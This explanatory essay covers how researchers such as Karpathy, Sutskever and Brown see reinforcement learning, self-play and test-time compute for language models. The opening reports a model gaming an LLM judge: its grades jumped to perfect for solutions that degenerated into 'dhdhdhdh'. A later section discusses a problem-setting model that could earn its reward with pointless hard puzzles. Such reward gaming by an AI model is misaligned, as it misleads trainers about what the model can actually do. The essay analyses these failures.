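Karpathy described a training run in which an LLM judge graded a model's solutions to mathematics problems. The scores suddenly jumped to perfect, but the solutions started sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had not been trained on anything like this and happened to give it full marks. Retraining the judge on this example would fix that one error, but others would remain. He thinks training against an LLM judge may work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

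He did not name the model or the lab, so the story is hard to check, but it fits DeepSeek's experience. Guo and colleagues also tried rewarding individual steps and found it hard to define a step or to tell whether one was correct. They had more success with LLM judges that compared a short final answer with a known correct one. The danger seems greatest when a judge has no correct answer to compare against.

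### Replies from Sutskever and Brown

Sutskever expects value functions to help with the lack of early feedback. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he gave the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows straight away that something went wrong. Similarly, a model might spend a thousand steps on an approach to a mathematics problem before concluding that it is unpromising. A value function could then penalise the decision to try that approach, long before the model gives an answer.

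DeepSeek had deliberately left out a value function. Guo and colleagues argue that it is hard to predict the final result from a partial answer, especially when a model may later notice a mistake and change course. A value function also usually requires a second network about as large as the model itself. When Patel raised the difficulty of learning such predictions, Sutskever said this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He gave no experimental evidence, but AlphaGo had learned a value function for Go, which is a simpler setting.

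A value function that learns from checked results should also be harder to fool than an LLM judge, since real successes and failures keep correcting it. But it needs those results to learn, so it does not solve the problem Karpathy raised in 2024, that tasks such as writing jokes and summaries have no objective score. Sutskever said that anything a lab can do with a value function it can also do without one, "just more slowly".

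Brown's reply is more relevant to tasks without an objective score. On the Latent Space podcast in 2025, he pointed to Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes a report. No simple test can identify the best possible report, yet the tool works well and people like using it. Brown sees this as proof that reasoning models can do well on tasks where success is hard to check.

Deep Research is good evidence that these models are useful outside mathematics and coding, but weaker evidence about how to train them. A model could learn to search and reason on questions with known answers, then apply those skills to open-ended reports. The reports also only have to be useful to people, which is a much lower standard than AlphaGo had to meet.

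### Karpathy's view of self-play

Even so, Karpathy called self-play "extremely powerful" in the October 2025 interview, citing AlphaGo and the role of competition in evolution. He suggested that one LLM could create increasingly difficult problems for another to solve. He said that no one had done this yet, but Absolute Zero and R-Zero had done it with small models earlier that year. He also said that he hadn't seen a convincing demonstration, which is easier to defend because neither experiment came close to the scale of a leading lab's models. Brown replied publicly that games like Go are an unusually favourable case for self-play.

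Karpathy is optimistic about self-play that starts from a pretrained model. He told Patel that OpenAI's early focus on games, which included Sutskever's wrestling experiments, was "a misstep". His own project there, an agent that used a keyboard and mouse on web pages, also came too early. Random clicking almost never earned a reward, so the agent had little to learn from. He now thinks a model first needs the knowledge and skills it gets from pretraining.

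His other criticisms apply to self-play too. A solver that learns only from whether its answers are right or wrong still gets little feedback from each attempt. Karpathy also says that LLM output is "silently collapsed", meaning that each sample looks fine but the samples are too similar. ChatGPT, he says, seems to have only about three jokes. He warns that a model gets worse if it trains on too much of its own output. A proposer with this problem could keep setting minor variations of the same exercise, and a program that checks answers would not detect the repetition.

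His later statements show little change. In December 2025, he called RL with checkable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). In a 2026 talk, summarised in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he argued that models improve fastest where success is easy to check, which is why they can be extremely good at code and mathematics but give foolish advice about whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash. He now treats code as easy to check, though in his 2024 post rewriting a program in another language was one of his examples of a task with no objective score. He does not seem to have revisited self-play publicly in 2026.

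## Which parts of AlphaGo does Noam Brown think carry over to language models?

Karpathy's criticisms are mostly about how an LLM learns from a score. Brown has paid more attention to how AlphaGo, once trained, spent time thinking before each move. He believes this part of AlphaGo has carried over to LLMs, and that self-play will be much harder to carry over.

On the Latent Space podcast in June 2025, he compared the two in three steps:

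| Step | AlphaGo | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human data | Human games of Go | Large amounts of internet text |
| Large-scale test-time compute | Tree search | Written reasoning |
| Self-play | Games against itself | Missing |

Brown repeated the comparison at Berkeley on 20 October 2025. The notes from that lecture, *Lecture 06* (2025), mark self-play for LLMs with "don't have that piece yet."

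The comparison simplifies AlphaGo's history, since the 2016 program trained through self-play before it used search in any match. The comparison also doesn't treat reinforcement learning from a true score as a separate step. LLMs already use this kind of learning, so they lack only part of AlphaGo's training method.

AlphaGo Zero learned without human data, but Brown doesn't expect LLMs to do the same. In a May 2026 conversation, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, he said researchers tried learning from scratch in the video game StarCraft and it "didn't work out very well", probably because a player has so many possible actions. An LLM has a similar problem. It chooses from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens or more at each step, compared with about 250 moves in Go, so a model that started by producing random text would almost never earn a reward. Brown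 thinks that enough reinforcement learning could overcome this in principle, but that it isn't practical.

### What thinking time was worth in poker and Go

Brown's confidence in test-time compute comes from his work on poker. He began his PhD in 2012, when researchers improved poker programs mainly by training larger ones for longer. In 2015 his team's program, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four top professionals. It had practised on almost a trillion hands, compared with perhaps 10 million in a professional's lifetime, and it still lost by a wide margin. In his TED talk *AI Won’t Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, Brown (2024) recalled that the program spent about 10 milliseconds on each decision, while the professionals sometimes thought for minutes.

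He then found that 20 seconds of thought improved the program as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer, according to VoiceTube's transcript of the talk. Brown assumed at first that this was a bug. He had scaled up his models by a factor of 100 in the previous three years.

The figure does not apply to games in general. Going from 10 milliseconds to 20 seconds is a 2,000-fold increase in thinking time. Brown told the same audience about a 2021 paper in which ten times more thinking helped only about as much as a tenfold increase in model size and training. The graph in Brown's Stanford slides that shows the value of planning also comes from a medium-sized poker game, which is simpler than the one the professionals played. Still, his team rebuilt its program around search, and in 2017 the new version, Libratus, easily beat four top professionals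 over 120,000 hands.

AlphaGo Zero allows a cleaner comparison because Silver and colleagues rated the same network with and without search. With five seconds per move, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185. When it simply played the network's favourite move, its rating was 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the version that beat Fan Hui. Elo ratings predict results through this formula, where d is the difference between two players' ratings:

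expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player with a 200-point rating lead should win about 76% of games. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program. That chance is too small to measure directly, and the ratings come from a tournament that included programs of intermediate strength. The network had also spent 40 days learning to copy the search, so search contributed a lot even to how it played without searching.

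### From poker to o1

In February 2023, LLMs had no equivalent to AlphaGo's search before each move. Brown, who was then at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, told Imbue that month that labs were scaling up training while the compute used to produce an answer stayed fixed.

In late 2021, Sutskever asked Brown when he expected artificial general intelligence. Brown said it was far off, because LLMs would first need a general way of reasoning and nobody knew how to build one. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought building it might not be so hard. Brown told Latent Space that he had been wrong about how long this would take, and that Sutskever and others at OpenAI had already been working on the problem.

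Brown joined OpenAI and by about October or November 2023 was convinced that the approach worked. He recalls that many colleagues saw the research mainly as a way to get more out of limited data, which also concerned Sutskever, rather than as a way to scale up test-time compute. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. According to VentureBeat, it scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. Thinking time explains only part of this gap, since OpenAI also trained o1 differently.

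Brown doubts that the same training would have done much for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. He says a pigeon would not get better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years. He thinks a model needs a certain amount of ability from pretraining before more thinking helps.

### How written reasoning differs from tree search

AlphaGo's search is a separate program that relies on the exact rules of Go and can return to any earlier position to try another branch. o1 writes one long text, in which it can try an approach, write something like "Wait, this is wrong" and try another. It has no exact rules for checking its intermediate steps, and the abandoned attempt stays in the text, where it can influence what the model writes next. This backtracking appeared during reinforcement learning, without OpenAI programming it. Brown's colleague Hunter Lightman told Sequoia Capital that he had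 doubted a model that predicts one token at a time would ever backtrack.

Written reasoning is less exact than tree search but much more general. AlphaGo's kind of search does not work in poker because players can't see their opponents' cards and so don't know the true position. Libratus used other methods that relied on poker having only 1,326 possible two-card hands. Those methods fail in the board game Stratego, where Brown puts the number of possible hidden arrangements at close to 40 factorial, or about 8 × 10⁴⁷. Written reasoning can be tried on any problem that someone can describe in text, although it won't always solve it.

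A cruder way to use test-time compute is to sample many answers and choose the most common one. Brown's slides give the example of Minerva, a Google model whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 33.6% to 50.3% this way. The gains stopped before 100 samples. A longer chain of reasoning can keep improving the answer because each step builds on earlier ones.

Thinking helps most when a correct answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Brown calls this difference the generator–verifier gap. Sudoku has a large gap, because anyone can check a finished grid. There is almost no gap when the question is what the capital of Bhutan is, because thinking longer doesn't help someone who doesn't know the answer.

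### Why self-play suits Go

Brown's argument against simply adding AlphaGo's third step starts with a mathematical property of two-player zero-sum games. Each player in such a game has a minimax strategy, which secures the best result that the player can guarantee against any opponent:

v = max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)]

Here x is the player's strategy, y is the opponent's and u(x, y) is the player's average winnings. The player chooses the x with the best worst case, and v is the average winnings that x guarantees.

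In rock-paper-scissors, let r, p and s be the probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The player's average result is p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. These add up to zero, so the lowest can't be above zero. It equals zero only if all three are zero, which requires r = p = s = ⅓. Playing each move with equal probability is therefore the minimax strategy, and no opponent can beat it on average.

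Brown says that copies playing each other and learning from their mistakes are "guaranteed" to converge to a minimax strategy. The standard version of this guarantee has conditions that he did not go through on the podcast:

- The game is a two-player zero-sum game.
- Both players learn in a way that drives their average regret towards zero. Regret is how much more a player would have won by using the best single strategy, chosen with hindsight, in every game so far.
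- The result applies to each player's average strategy over the whole of training. If both average regrets are at most ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε by abandoning its average strategy.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the average matters. A program that always learns the best reply to its latest self moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never settles. But averaged over each full cycle, it plays each option a third of the time, which is the minimax strategy. The 2016 AlphaGo and the simulated wrestlers reduced the risk of such cycles by training against older versions of themselves.

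The guarantee also weakens in large games, where a neural network can only approximate the calculation. Sokota (2023) noted in *Reinforcement Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that the field had long lacked algorithms that do well in large games with hidden information. AlphaGo Zero had no proof that it would converge either, even though Go has no hidden information. Silver and colleagues reported that it learned smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier research had suggested.

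A strategy that never loses to anyone is clearly what a player wants in Go, but this is less clear in poker. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins an average of 0.25 points a game, while the minimax strategy only breaks even on average. Similarly, the poker program Libratus beat poor players, but a human expert would have won more from them. Brown estimates that poker programs of the mid-2010s needed about 10,000 hands to learn an opponent's habits, while a good human needs about a dozen.

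### Where it fails: Diplomacy

Brown ran into a more serious problem with Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate alliances and then decide whether to keep their promises. He helped build Cicero, a program that ranked in the top 10% of human players in 2022, and he won the game's world championship himself in 2025. His team first treated the game like poker and computed a strategy that would be safe against anyone. This failed because success in Diplomacy depends on the other players' cooperation.

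Brown compares this to sitting at a table where everyone speaks French. The sensible thing is to speak French too. Suppose two people score 1 if they choose the same language and 0 otherwise. Copies of an English-speaking program would score 1 with each other and have no reason to change, but they would score 0 at the French table. The minimax strategy is to choose each language half the time, which guarantees an average of 0.5, but adapting to the table by speaking French would score 1.

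Self-play can therefore converge perfectly and still produce a program that people can't work with. *Lecture 06* records Brown's suggested alternative, which is to find the best response to a population of players. That requires knowing something about the population, and an LLM that has to work with people learns little about them by playing copies of itself.

### The 30-digit multiplication problem

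Mathematics has no opponent, so self-play needs an artificial one, such as a proposer that sets problems and wins when the solver fails. This is a two-player zero-sum game, but Brown points out that the proposer could win by asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers. That problem is hard for an LLM, but practising it does little to make the model a better mathematician.

Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the two experiments with models that set their own problems, change the proposer's reward. The table compares their rules with pure competition, in which the proposer earns the share of attempts that fail:

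| Share of attempts solved | Pure competition | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Absolute Zero differs from pure competition only at the extremes, while R-Zero favours problems of medium difficulty. R-Zero's column applies when the solver's most common answer is correct. If the solver gave the same wrong answer in half of its attempts and various other wrong answers in the rest, the proposer would still earn the full 1.0.

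Neither rule rewards usefulness. A proposer can adjust the difficulty of multiplication by changing the number of digits. Suppose that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² small steps and the solver gets each one right 99.9% of the time. It will solve 26-digit problems about half the time, since 0.999⁶⁷⁶ is about 0.51, and R-Zero's rule gives the proposer a reward of 0.98. If practice raises the solver's accuracy to 99.99% per step, the proposer can move on to 83 digits and get almost the full reward again. Difficulty would keep pace with skill, as it does in Go, but the model would learn only long multiplication.

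Penalising repetition would help, but the proposer could switch to another pointless puzzle. Brown concluded that the hard part is choosing what to optimise. When Latent Space asked him what the new objective should be, he did not offer one and said that many people were thinking about it.

Results from small models suggest that self-play with an imperfect objective can still be useful. The poker training in *SPIRAL* improved a model's mathematics, so self-play can help even when it does not converge to anything valuable in itself. Brown's argument does not rule this out, but he was discussing self-play as a route to superintelligence, and a model that gets better at using what it already knows is still a long way from that.

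### Longer thinking and many agents

Brown nevertheless leads OpenAI's work on multi-agent reasoning, in which AIs interact with each other. He told Latent Space that today's AIs are like "the cavemen of AI". He argues that human brains have changed little since the time of cavemen, and that people can now build semiconductors because billions of humans cooperated and competed over thousands of years. He thinks billions of AIs could build up knowledge in a similar way. In his 2026 Stanford slides, he adds that these AIs would specialise and share what they learn.

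This resembles the society of agents that Sutskever imagined in 2018, except that LLMs already have language. It also has the problem Brown raised about the objective. Human civilisation could test many of its ideas against the world, but a billion agents that only talked to each other could not. Brown's example of such a test, in his May 2026 conversation, was people banging rocks together and seeing at once that they had made fire.

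Using several agents also saves time, because they can work at once, whereas a single chain of reasoning has to be written in order and eventually takes too long. According to Brown's slides, o1 thought for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes and OpenAI's 2025 IMO model for hours, and systems that coordinate many model calls now work for days or weeks. Long runs also slow down research, because testing a model that thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks. Brown called this the strongest case for expecting AI progress to take a long time.

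Most of his 2026 talks are about what this means for testing. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown argues that a single benchmark score doesn't show how much a model improves with more computation, and proposes plotting performance against compute instead. He made a similar case on No Priors in June. In his Stanford slides, he applies the argument to safety tests, where testers typically spend less than $100 on a task that a government could spend $10 million on.

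### What OpenAI's mathematics results add

At the 2025 IMO, an experimental OpenAI model produced proofs at gold-medal level. According to Scientific American, it worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, the same as the human contestants, without internet access or mathematical software. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* attributes the result to scaling test-time compute from seconds to hours.

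In 2026 an OpenAI model went beyond competition problems and disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about the planar unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, but the model found a construction in which the number of pairs grows faster than that. Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Noam Brown* describes it as a general-purpose model, which supports Brown's preference for general reasoning over search methods built for one domain. According to *Begin Proof*, outside mathematicians took a week to verify the construction. That is slower than scoring a game of Go, but very short compared with the roughly 80 years the problem had been open, so the generator–verifier gap was large.

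The result shows that an LLM can discover something experts had missed, as AlphaGo did with some of its moves. It is weaker evidence about how much test-time compute contributed, because a better-trained model might also have needed less time. Separating the effects of training and test-time compute would require testing the same model on the same problems under different time limits, in a comparison like the one for AlphaGo Zero.

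The Erdős result is even weaker evidence about self-play. OpenAI has said that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but it does not appear to have said whether it used self-play to train the model behind the Erdős result. Brown declined to describe his team's multi-agent methods in June 2025, and he gave his Berkeley lecture, which described self-play as still missing from LLMs, months before the result.
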